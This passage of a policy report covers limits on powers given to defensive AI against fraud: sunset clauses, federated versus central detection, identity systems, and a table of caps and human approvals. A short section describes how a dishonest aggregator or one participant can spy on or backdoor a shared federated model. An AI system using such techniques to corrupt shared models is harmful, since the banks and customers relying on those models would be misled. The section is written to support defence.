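A power can also outlive the emergency that justified it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it several times. It ended in November 2017, just after a new counterterrorism law made versions of some of its powers part of ordinary law. A study that tracked only states of emergency would wrongly count this as a case in which all the emergency powers ended.

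### France's Olympic cameras

A French law of May 2023 allowed police and transport companies to try AI analysis of surveillance video at large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software alerted a human operator to eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned bag, a crowd surge or a person in a closed area. The law banned facial recognition and set the trial to end on March 31, 2025.

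It also required an evaluation, which was unusually thorough. Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a report by the upper house's law committee, summarized the results. The users deployed the software 47 times, on about 800 cameras, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. Alerts led the Paris police to intervene once and the national railway seven times, at a cost of more than €110,000 per intervention. The software was fairly good at noticing intruders and overcrowding, but very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. These numbers may understate its usefulness, because so many officers were on the streets during the Games that they needed few alerts.

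The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), found no breach of civil liberties in the trial itself and left the decision about its future to politicians. The senators thought the results were insufficient to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, so they recommended extending the trial.

Parliament then tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. On April 24, 2025, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the extension because it had no link to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. The trial had already reached its end date, so the sunset clause worked for a while, but only because of a rule about amendments, not the poor results.

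A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until the end of 2027. In 2026 the government asked for three more years. A committee of the lower house voted to delete the extension, and *Amendement N°CL318*, by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, cited the evaluations as evidence that the software did not work. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, called it indispensable, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. He was asking to extend a trial in which he had been one of the main users, as head of the Paris police. The final law, of August 18, 2026, extended the trial to the end of 2030.

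The new law also widened the trial. The first version covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events and the transport serving them. The current one adds buildings and public places that face a serious threat, and the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as likely sites, according to Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026). Permits used to last a month and can now last three. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that officials can renew them for as long as the threat continues, which could make the surveillance nearly permanent. Both extensions kept the ban on facial recognition and the rule that a person decides what to do about an alert. In October 2026, the trial still excluded protest marches.

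### El Salvador's monthly votes

El Salvador declared a state of exception on March 27, 2022, after gangs killed more than 80 people in a few days. The constitution limits such a measure to 30 days but allows extensions while the circumstances that prompted it continue. On November 24, 2026, the Legislative Assembly approved the 57th extension, which runs to December 26. Only one deputy voted against it, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026).

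El Salvador's state of exception suspends detainees' right to a defense, the 72-hour limit on holding someone before they see a judge, and the privacy of communications. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026), citing the decree, reports that the authorities have detained more than 93,694 people and courts have convicted more than 12,500. After more than four and a half years, convictions amount to about 13 percent of detentions. Amaya's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* reports that the legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario has counted at least 592 deaths in custody and believes 94 percent of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member.

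The effect on crime appears to be large. The official homicide rate peaked at 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). It had already fallen to about 18 by 2021, so most of the decline came before the state of exception. But it then fell to about 2 by 2024, and the arrest of so many suspected gang members is the most obvious explanation. The government produces these figures, and critics think they leave out some deaths, such as killings by the police. Even if the true 2024 rate were several times as high, it would still be far below the 2015 rate.

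This success makes the power harder to end. The government first justified it by citing a wave of killings, and now cites extortion ordered from abroad, encrypted messages and attempts to recruit minors. Nobody defined in advance when the emergency would be over. If the test had been a homicide rate below 5 per 100,000 people for a full year, the country would have met it long ago by the government's own figures.

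Frequent votes have not helped. If each one had carried even a 5 percent chance of ending the measure, independently of the others, the chance of 57 extensions in a row would have been:

0.95^57 ≈ 0.05

The real chance at each vote was probably much lower, because the president's party and its allies control the Assembly. The deputies also spend little time on the question. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that they skipped committee discussion of October's extension, which lets the government buy goods outside the procurement law.

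### Section 702's expiry dates

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, which officials can later search. Congress created the power in 2008 and set it to expire at the end of 2012, but has since extended it to 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2026, sometimes by only a few months.

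The Section 702 surveillance power lapsed in June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A temporary extension also failed, with opposition from both parties.

The lapse has changed very little so far. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court approves the collection each year, and that the law allows it to continue until the current approval runs out. That will be on March 17, 2027, nine months after the expiry date. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but wanted a renewal soon in case internet companies stopped complying.

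The expiry dates have given Congress some bargaining power. The House bill would require monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American's information and create criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Officials are now pressing for a renewal before January because the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who supports the power, thinks a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Lawmakers would then have to reject the whole bill to reject the surveillance.

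Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter from more than two dozen groups opposing that plan. They object that officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also think reform is more urgent because AI makes it easier to analyze Americans' data in bulk. A power can therefore grow between renewals even if the law stays the same.

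The dispute also shows why a renewal report should not rely on the agency's own records. The FBI's director told Congress that more than 99 percent of its searches complied with the rules. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics in Homeland Security News Wire, says a court had criticized the government for using filtering tools to look up Americans without logging these as searches. If so, the compliance rate leaves out the searches that most needed checking. An auditor of a defensive AI would similarly need the banks' records of frozen accounts as well as the AI's log.

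### What an expiry date can cost

The most serious drawback of expiry dates is that a power may lapse in the middle of a crisis. If a national fraud system prevents $3 million in theft a day, and a deadlocked legislature renews its authority two weeks late, criminals take an extra $42 million. Lawmakers who expect a disruption could renew the power for longer than usual, as ICANN did with its root-key signatures in 2020.

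Staggering the expiry dates reduces the loss from a lapse. If the fraud system has six separate powers that expire two months apart, and each prevents an equal share of the theft, a two-week lapse of one power costs $7 million. The saving will be smaller if the powers depend on one another. For example, a system that can no longer read payment records cannot choose which payments to hold.

A wind-down period also helps, as Section 702 shows, but nine months is long enough to remove most of the pressure to decide. A fraud system could have a two-week period in which it places no new holds without a person's approval and staff review the existing ones.

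Criminals might also wait for a power to end. A gang that knows when automatic holds will stop could prepare its mule accounts and move the money that day. There is little evidence that criminals do this, and the three cases suggest that waiting would usually fail because governments so often renew. It is more likely to work when a renewal is publicly in doubt. Staggered expiry dates help here too, since the defenses would never all be off at once. Deciding on renewal a month before the expiry date would also give banks time to prepare other protections.

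The last drawback is lower investment. A company that spends $12 million on a tool and earns $3 million a year from it needs four years to break even. Under a two-year authorization, it would risk losing half its money, so it might charge more or build something worse. A government could promise to cover part of the loss if it ends the power. This would cost public money, but it would also give the company less reason to lobby for renewal.

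The French trial suggests that a short deadline can harm both the tool and its evaluation, and that a trial too short to measure anything will almost certainly be extended. On a tight schedule, the interior ministry dropped drones and software that learns as it runs, and the users tested only two products. Apart from the Olympics, most deployments lasted two or three days. The senators then found the results inconclusive and recommended more time.

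### Conditions for renewal

Conditional renewal would set the test for extending a power before the power begins. A legislature might give a fraud system the power to hold payments for one year, and renew that power only if independent auditors find that the system prevented a stated amount of theft and wrongly held the payments of fewer than a stated number of people. France required an evaluation but did not specify what result would end the trial, so supporters and opponents could cite the same report. A weakness of fixed conditions is that people who want the power to continue will try to influence the measurements.

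The makeup of a legislature seems to matter more than how often it votes. El Salvador's Assembly could have ended the state of exception in any month and never has, while the US Congress votes on Section 702 only every few years and let it lapse. Members of both American parties opposed a renewal, whereas almost nobody in the Salvadoran Assembly opposes the president. Requiring some opposition votes for each renewal would help where the governing party holds most of the seats, but it would also let a small minority end a useful defense.

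Lawmakers should also vote on a renewal separately, and it should add no new powers. Otherwise, lawmakers who only want to keep existing powers from lapsing may end up approving a wider system, as in France, or be unable to reject a surveillance power without also rejecting a defense budget, as reform groups fear in the United States. Forethought includes sunset clauses among its safeguards for a government-run AI project, and expects officials to design such a project during a crisis from whatever plans already exist. Those plans would therefore need to include the conditions for ending the powers.

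## Whether federated verification catches as much crime as central systems

A sunset clause limits how long a defensive AI keeps its powers, but a central system could do a lot of harm before those powers expire. Federated verification is meant to keep any single system from having that much power. Whether it is worth using depends largely on how many schemes separate banks miss because each sees only its own part of the scheme.

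### Data, judgment and the power to act

Payment data is centralized if one body can see everyone's transactions. Judgment is centralized if one model or agency decides which transactions look criminal. The power to act is centralized if one body can block payments or freeze accounts everywhere.

A country can centralize payment data, fraud models, or the authority to stop payments and freeze accounts without centralizing the other two. A payment network may have a record of every transfer but no authority to stop one. Banks may share a single fraud model while keeping their records to themselves. Police who can order every bank to freeze a suspect's accounts, as in Thailand, don't need a database of everyone's payments.

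Centralizing data, models, and the power to act also creates different dangers. Someone who steals a central database learns a great deal about people but can't use it to freeze their accounts. A bad rule in a shared model could cause every bank to misjudge customers at once. Central power to act adds most to the risk that a system could be used in a takeover. It does little to improve detection, because finding a mule account takes data and judgment, but it may help stop money moving quickly between banks.

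### Training one model without pooling the records

Federated learning trains a single AI model on records that stay in many places. A coordinator, usually called the aggregator, sends every bank the same starting model, which is essentially a long list of numbers. Each bank trains its copy on its own records of past payments, which changes some of the numbers, then sends the changes to the aggregator but keeps the records. The aggregator averages the changes, often giving more weight to banks with more data, and sends out the updated model. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

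Suppose one number in the model controls how suspicious a payment to a new recipient looks. Three banks of equal size propose changing it by +10, +4 and −2. The aggregator needs only the average, +4, but each bank's change may reveal something about its customers if the aggregator sees it. The Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub warns in *Project Aurora* (2023) that an attacker could reconstruct original data from such updates.

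Secure aggregation hides the individual changes. Banks A and B secretly agree on a random number, say 30. A and C agree on 12, and B and C agree on 5. In each pair, one bank adds the number and the other subtracts it:

A sends 10 + 30 + 12 = 52

B sends 4 − 30 + 5 = −21

C sends −2 − 12 − 5 = −19

The three messages reveal no bank's true change, but they add up to 12, so the average is still 4. If one bank loses its connection, the random numbers no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) solved this problem by having participants use Shamir's method to split their secrets among themselves, so that the others can remove the missing bank's numbers.

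The aggregator is still the weakest point. It usually decides who takes part, so it can group one honest bank with fake ones, subtract the fake banks' updates from the total, and read the honest bank's update. It can also send different models to different banks. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a dishonest aggregator can isolate one bank's update this way, even when the encryption works as designed.

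Besides spying, an aggregator could alter the model it distributes to every bank, for example by adding a rule that flags donations to one political party. It would then control what the banks flag, even though the records stayed with them. A participating bank, or an intruder inside one, could also corrupt the model. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) found that a single attacker taking part in a single round could train a shared model to make a mistake of the attacker's choosing. Secure aggregation makes this harder to catch because it hides the attacker's update along with everyone else's.

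Banks can protect themselves by testing each new model before installing it. Each bank could run the model on its own past cases and on planted examples, such as ordinary donations to several parties, and keep the previous version ready. The aggregator could publish a hash of each model so that banks can confirm they all received the same one. But if testing takes a week, the bank must wait that long to detect any fraud patterns that only the new model has learned.

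### Project Hertha: what a central view adds

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England, tested how much a payment system's operator could contribute to detecting crime. The operator sees transfers between all the banks but knows little about the people making them. Each bank knows its own customers well but sees only its part of a scheme.

The researchers simulated a national payment system with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. They trained AI models on anonymized bank data to produce realistic spending, then added 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types, which experts helped design. Criminals used 1 percent of the accounts. The operator's model received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. The banks' models received everything a bank normally knows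 about its customers, including cash and card use.

Every model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it rated riskiest, so a model that caught more illicit accounts flagged fewer innocent ones. The separate banks found 44 percent of the illicit accounts and the operator found 39 percent. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent, an improvement of about 12 percent. On three types of scheme absent from the training data, the scores raised the share found from 33 to 41 percent, which the hub reports as a 26 percent improvement.

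With the overall gain, the bank in the earlier example of false positives would catch about 900 more of its 18,000 criminal accounts and wrongly flag 900 fewer customers. That is worth having, but the hub itself calls the improvement small. The operator helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, doubling detection accuracy for some of them. It helped much less when a scheme involved few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

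The operator did worse because it had thinner data, as the hub points out, so these results don't show that separate banks are better than a central system. Hertha measured the benefit of a limited central view, and a system with all the banks' records in one place, which nobody tested, might find considerably more. The gap may also depend on the model, since a newer deep learning model raised the operator's overall score by 15 percent.

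The banks made the decisions, and the operator could neither freeze an account nor require a bank to investigate one. When banks relied entirely on the operator's scores, the results were about 10 percent worse than with the banks' own monitoring. The best results came when each bank compared the operator's scores with its past investigations and learned when to trust them. In this experiment, leaving judgment with each bank helped catch criminals as well as limiting the operator's power.

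The operator also depended on the banks for confirmed cases. A model trained on such cases found 39 percent of illicit accounts, while one that only looked for unusual behavior found 6 percent. Banks would therefore have to keep telling the operator which flagged accounts turned out to be criminal. If they dismissed their investigators because the central model seemed good enough, the operator would gradually lose the information it needed to keep the model effective.

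### Isolated, federated and central detection

Project Aurora came closer to comparing federated and central systems directly. Its artificial data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Institutions that worked alone with conventional rules found at most 25 percent of the money launderers. Machine learning more than doubled that, even when institutions still worked alone.

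The researchers then tested four ways for institutions to work together. National systems that each pooled one country's data found about 60 percent of the launderers, and a system that pooled every country's data found about 75 percent. In a hybrid design, each country pooled its own data and the countries used federated learning to train a shared model, which found 70 percent. A fully decentralized design, in which every institution kept its own data, did slightly worse than the hybrid.

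The hub advertises a threefold improvement, but this compares the best central system with isolated rules. The central system found less than 50 percent more crime than isolated machine learning did, which means much of the gain came from better software. The figure for full decentralization is also uncertain, because it is just under 70 percent in Aurora's detailed results, but the summary describes it as twice as good as isolated rules, or about 50 percent. If the summary is right, federated learning added nothing to what each institution could find with its own machine learning.

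The difference in false positives was larger. Compared with isolated rules, full decentralization reduced them by 40 percent, about the same as isolated machine learning, while the central cross-border system reduced them by 80 percent. If the isolated rules wrongly flagged 10,000 customers, the decentralized system would wrongly flag 6,000 and the central one 2,000. Having no central database would therefore harm honest customers as well as fraud victims.

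A money laundering loop helps explain the gap. Suppose money goes from account A to B to C to D and back to A. If one bank has A and B and another has C and D, each sees only ordinary payments arriving and leaving. Federated learning can train both banks' models to treat loops as suspicious, but neither bank can see that it has half of one.

*Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (Ceydeli, Wang and Atasu, 2026) tested schemes of this kind on artificial networks divided among 15 institutions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a central model scored 97, isolated models averaged 71, and ordinary federated learning scored 74. Combining the banks' models after every training step, instead of occasionally, raised the score to 92, and it rose to 94 when the banks also exchanged numerical summaries of accounts that dealt with other banks' customers. The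 summaries contain no raw transaction details, but this design requires constant communication, and each bank must know which outside accounts its customers deal with. More frequent exchange would also give a dishonest participant more material to analyze.

Ordinary federated learning did much better in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chipmaker NVIDIA with J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and a security company. The study simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each and compared models by F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model catches every fraud and flags no legitimate payments. Isolated models scored 0.643, the federated model 0.903 and a central model 0.925.

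The frauds in this test mostly showed up in details that a single bank could see, such as the payer's location, the age of the account and the amount. Federated learning suits this case well because each bank had seen only some types of fraud and needed to learn from the others' experience, but not to see their records. When Roth and colleagues added random noise during training to protect customers' privacy, the score fell from 0.920 to 0.879 under a moderate setting and 0.791 under a strict one. They assumed that every bank was honest and did not test what would happen if one tried to corrupt the model.

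Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions (Swift 2025). Its federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. According to Google Cloud, which supplied technology for the trial, the banks began with a model that Swift had already trained and used secure aggregation to combine their updates. The trial shows that cooperation helps, but it doesn't show whether a federated model catches as much fraud as a central one, because Swift did not report a comparison between them or the number of false positives.

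| Test | Working alone | Federated | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora: launderers found | Over 50% | Just under 70%, or about 50% in the summary | 60% national, 75% cross-border |
| Ceydeli and colleagues: score out of 100 | 71 | 74, or 94 with constant exchange | 97 |
| Roth and colleagues: F1 score | 0.643 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Swift: known frauds found, relative to one institution | 1 | 2 | Not reported |

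Federated systems therefore seem to catch nearly as much fraud as central ones when a single bank can see the signs of it. They fall further behind on criminal networks that span several banks, unless the banks exchange much more than occasional model updates.

### The missing test on real payments

All these experiments used artificial payments, because banks cannot easily share real records and nobody knows how many criminals those records contain. In artificial data, the researchers decide what crime looks like, so a model may only learn to find what they put there. Artificial criminals also don't change their methods after a bank blocks them. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025), a survey, warns that a controlled dataset can produce better results than the messy and sometimes adversarial data of real money laundering.

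It is hard to tell whether the differences between the experiments and real conditions favor federated or central systems. Banks' real records use different formats and contain different mistakes, which would make a central database harder to build than the experiments suggest. Real attackers would try to corrupt a shared model, which would make federated learning look worse. Money launderers who knew that each bank could see only its own records would presumably divide their schemes among more banks.

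Early results on real payments don't settle whether federated verification catches as much crime as central systems. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud*, from November 2026, reports that the bank trained one model on its own card, bank transfer and wire data. The model improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5 percent over the bank's earlier specialized models, and fraud detection on transfers through the US clearing network ACH by 27.4 percent. JPMorgan, a very large bank, did this without sharing data with anyone, but a small bank with fewer past cases to learn from may not be able to do the same.

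India is running the most relevant trials. NewsX's *Worried About UPI Fraud By Scamsters?* reports that the operator of UPI, India's instant-payment system, has begun a pilot with nearly a dozen banks. Each bank runs the operator's AI model on its own transactions and sends the operator the risk scores. The operator follows the money across banks, and its alerts may let banks freeze a transaction before the funds disappear. In July, the Finance Ministry told parliament that seven banks were sharing data on a separate pilot platform and that 29 were using a government-backed tool to find mule accounts, according to TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). By September, a new corporation for sharing payment intelligence was working with eight banks, according to IANS's *IDPIC running on pilot basis in 8 banks to boost cyber resilience* (2026).

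None of these accounts includes detection rates. The ministry also told parliament that the UPI operator offers all banks a service that can decline payments as well as raise alerts, so in India a central system that judges payments is already close to having the power to block them. Swift has promised a second phase with real transactions, and the BIS Innovation Hub announced in 2025 that Aurora would lead to real-world trials. A fair test would run a federated model and a central one on the same real payments for several months, with neither able to block anything, and then have investigators check the flags from both.

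### Aadhaar and the cost of one identity system

Identity checks involve the same choice between central and federated systems. India's Aadhaar is the largest central system, with more than 1.3 billion numbers issued. A government authority stores each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. When a bank or ration shop submits a fingerprint and an Aadhaar number, the authority reports whether they match. It can also deactivate a number, so the same body holds the data, makes the judgment and has some power to act.

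A central database lets the authority compare a new applicant with everyone already enrolled and refuse to issue a second number, which separate identity providers cannot easily do. But preventing duplicate identities does not necessarily prevent theft. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment on Aadhaar checks for subsidized food in the state of Jharkhand, covering 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring a fingerprint did not by itself reduce the amount of food that went missing, likely because a dishonest shopkeeper can check a customer's fingerprint correctly and then hand over too little rice. The requirement did reduce the benefits of people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number by 10 percent.

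Officials later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Losses fell sharply, but so did the benefits people received. Central data therefore helped to reduce theft, but some people who had done nothing wrong received less.

In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar, the national identity number, for welfare and tax but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. The ruling limited how much of daily life could depend on one number. This can limit the damage from abuse, because deactivating a number does more harm when a person needs it for food, banking and a phone than when it has a single use.

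### Why GOV.UK Verify failed

The UK tried the opposite approach with GOV.UK Verify, launched in 2016. People chose a company, such as Experian or the Post Office, to confirm their identity for government services. A government-run hub passed on the result without revealing to the company which service the person was using, or to the service which company had checked them.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) found that 3.6 million people had signed up, against a target of 25 million by 2020. Of those who tried to sign up, 48 percent succeeded, although the government had expected 90 percent. Companies relied on evidence such as credit histories and passports, which many benefit claimants lacked. Departments also had trouble matching verified people to departmental records, and several kept or built their own systems. The government closed Verify in 2023 and replaced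 it with One Login, which it runs itself.

Most of these problems had little to do with federation. A central system would also struggle to identify someone with no passport or credit history, unless it could consult other government records. But federation made the project harder to manage, because companies, departments and the hub's operator all had to cooperate, and the departments had little reason to.

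Verify was also less federated than it looked. Brandão, Christin, Danezis and an anonymous coauthor examined its design in *Toward Mending Two Nation-Scale Brokered Identification Systems* (2015) and found that the hub could link a person's visits to different services, and that someone who took control of it could impersonate people without being noticed. The companies held the identity records, but everything passed through the hub, which had a similar position to the aggregator in federated learning.

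### Europe's wallet and proof of personhood

The European Union's digital identity wallet allows everyday checks without a central hub. Under a 2024 regulation, a person keeps digital credentials on a phone and chooses what to show. A shop could learn that a customer is over 18 without learning the customer's name, and the authority that issued the credential would not need to know about the purchase. Each member state must offer at least one wallet by late December 2026, though using it is voluntary, and many banks will have to accept it about a year later. The wallet has not yet been used widely enough to show whether it reduces fraud.

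A group of cryptographers reviewed the technical plans in 2024 and warned that the proposed signatures could make people traceable. If two websites received the same signature from a wallet, they could compare records and learn that they had the same customer. Issuing many single-use credentials reduces this risk, but an issuer that cooperates with the websites might still recognize the credentials. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials, which produce a new proof for each use, so that nobody can link one proof to another.

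Even with better cryptography, the state would still issue the main identity credential and could revoke it. A government could therefore exclude an opponent without knowing where that person had used the wallet. The damage would depend on whether banks and other services still accepted a passport or some other credential.

Personhood credentials would reveal even less. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose them in *Personhood Credentials* to prove that an account belongs to a real person without identifying that person. An issuer checks that someone is a person and has not already received a credential. The person's device then creates a different pseudonym for each website and proves that it is backed by a valid credential. The website can limit each person to one account, but neither the website nor the issuer can connect that account to the person's accounts elsewhere.

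This could hinder an AI that runs thousands of fake profiles on a dating site. A gang that wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from 10,000 people, which would cost $500,000 at $50 each. The requirement would do much less to stop a gang that needs only 20 accounts. People could also sell their credentials, as some now sell access to their bank accounts, or let an AI use them. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers so that no single one decides who counts as a person, but someone could then get a credential from each.

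Improving identity checks of any kind would not expose fraud in which the people moving the money are who they claim to be. The home buyer in Missouri was the real sender, and the owner of the mule account was also a real person. Neither an identity wallet nor a fingerprint check would have revealed that a scammer was deceiving them both.

### The order against information silos

The US government has made the strongest official case for combining data. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. The order requires agencies to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allows. It also directs agencies to share and combine records, and calls for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programs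 it funds, including data held by outside companies.

The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. During the pandemic, criminals used the same Social Security numbers to claim unemployment benefits in several states, and each state saw only its own claim. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, including payments on claims filed in several states or in the names of dead people and federal prisoners. Investigators could find these payments only by comparing records from different places.

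Sharing one useful dataset can also help quickly. When the Treasury gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments within five months. A law had kept the complete list from the Treasury's payment-checking service, the kind of barrier that the order's supporters complain about.

But neither example required unfettered access. A state can ask whether a Social Security number has appeared in another state's claims and receive a yes or no. State unemployment agencies already had a shared service for this kind of check before the order. The Treasury needed only a list of deaths, not the rest of the information in people's Social Security files.

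Critics also object that data collected to prevent fraud can serve other purposes. In May 2025 the Agriculture Department cited the order when it demanded personal data about food aid recipients from the states. A group of states sued, partly because they feared the government would use the data for immigration enforcement. In October a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand for those states. The tax agency had agreed in April to help immigration authorities find people's addresses. People who expect a benefits office to share their records with immigration authorities may stop applying for help they are entitled to.

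A 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act offers some protection against mistakes. It generally requires agencies to have a written agreement before they match records for benefits programs, and to verify the results independently before they cut anyone's payments. Michigan's unemployment system showed the danger of treating a computer match as proof of guilt. Verification slows the response to fraud, but it keeps agencies from punishing people based on a match alone.

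Five days after the order on silos, Trump signed another expanding the Treasury's checks on federal payments before they go out. Each order has a reasonable purpose, but together they bring data, judgment and the power to stop payments closer to one place. Only weeks earlier, the Treasury had accidentally given Marko Elez write access in a system with far narrower access rules than the order on silos called for.

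Central access probably has an advantage in finding patterns that nobody has thought to ask about. Yes-or-no checks can reveal a duplicate claim, but they may miss a gang that uses hundreds of different names and moves the money through a few companies. Aurora and the loop experiments suggest this advantage could be substantial. The order neither required agencies to measure the advantage nor made their access depend on how much additional fraud they found.

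## What the limits cost together and when they are worth it

Each limit on a defensive AI changes how well the others work. A hold that expires after a day needs less approval beforehand than one that can last for months. Eight banks that each keep their own keys need more people on call than one agency would. Together, the limits are worth having only if they reduce the chance of someone capturing the system by enough to justify the extra crime they allow.

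### A design for a national response

Suppose a country the size of the UK lets each bank run its own defensive AI and exchange warnings with other banks. The police run their own system, unconnected to the banks' systems, for AI-driven disorder such as floods of fake emergency calls. The caps and times below are illustrative.

| Action | May AI act alone? | Cap | Who approves | How it ends | Permission expires |
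|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a payment | Yes | None | Nobody | Staff clear the flag | After a year |
| Delay a payment | Yes | 1 in 400 of the bank's daily payments | A fraud manager, above the cap | The bank sends it after 24 hours unless staff extend the delay | After a year |
| Lock a login or isolate a computer | Yes | 1 percent of logins or machines at once | Security staff, above the cap | Access returns after an hour | After a year |
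| Hold a disputed sum | Yes | 500 an hour per bank, £5,000 each | A reviewer, above either cap | The bank releases it after 72 hours unless a reviewer extends the hold | After six months |
| Freeze a whole account | No | 200 a day per bank | One reviewer, or two for parties, newspapers and courts | It ends after seven days unless renewed, and the customer keeps money to live on | After six months |
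| Freeze many accounts together | No | 4,000 accounts | Three of five key holders at each bank, who tell a court at once | Banks restore the saved settings after 48 hours | After 90 days |
| Disable a phone line or online account | No | One per order | A police officer and a judge | The provider restores it after 14 days | After six months |
| Send a patrol or drone | No | Units on duty | A dispatcher | The dispatcher recalls it | After six months |
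| Change the rules or caps | No | One change per approval | Three of five key holders from separate bodies | Banks reinstall the previous version | After three months |
| Detain a person | Never | None applies | An officer, then a judge | Release and compensation | No permission exists |
| Cut communications in an area | Never | Smallest workable area | A minister and a judge | Service returns after six hours | No permission exists |

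For actions marked "no" in the table, the AI may prepare a request for a person to decide. For actions marked "never", it may supply records but may not recommend the action.

Some of these entries follow existing practice. The payment delay resembles the one in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which covers only sterling payments within the UK. A national design would need another rule for payments abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that losses from scams involving such payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

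The cap on delays is slightly above the highest official estimate of how many payments look suspicious. The Treasury expected 0.04 to 0.24 percent of payments, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million, to trigger a fraud alert, according to RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion by the committee that checks the government's cost estimates. The Treasury estimated that banks would gain £9.3 million a year, or about £1 per alert. It did not estimate the cost of delays to honest customers, which could easily be more than that. The committee also rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak.

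Singapore's orders restricting the bank accounts of scam victims who insist on paying show how drastic powers can work on a small scale. Police had issued 12 by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved. Two orders had ended because they reached the limit of five extensions. Singapore has not made the restrictions more flexible, for example by allowing small transactions automatically, because banks said this would require significant changes to their systems. Police can approve withdrawals individually for 12 people, but a country that froze thousands of accounts would need those changes.

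In Singapore, an order also stays in force during an appeal, according to Rahmat Lim's *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*. The automatic end dates in the table therefore matter more, because they help people whose appeals are slow. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (2026), which provides for orders against services that enable scams, is a likely precedent for disabling phone lines and online accounts.

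The design also needs a fallback for an AI that performs badly. Jagtiani and colleagues propose that an AI tool for reviewing alerts return to read-only mode if it does no better than the bank's previous process within four weeks. They would also give the chief compliance officer a veto over any automation that touches customers' money.

### How the limits affect one another

A cap and an automatic release together limit how many sums a faulty AI can hold at once. With a cap of 500 holds an hour and a 72-hour limit on each, an AI whose fault nobody noticed could be holding 36,000 sums. Ending each hold after four hours would reduce that maximum to 2,000. A bank that finds 36,000 unacceptable can shorten the holds instead of lowering the cap, so that the AI can still respond to a sudden attack. But reviewers would then have less time to find the holds worth extending.

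Reversible actions also need less prior approval. The Treasury's best estimate is that 0.12 percent of payments would trigger an alert, which would give UK banks about 22,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them all would take about 140 shifts. If a delay ends within a day and the bank pays any resulting charges, staff can check a sample instead and spend their time on freezes.

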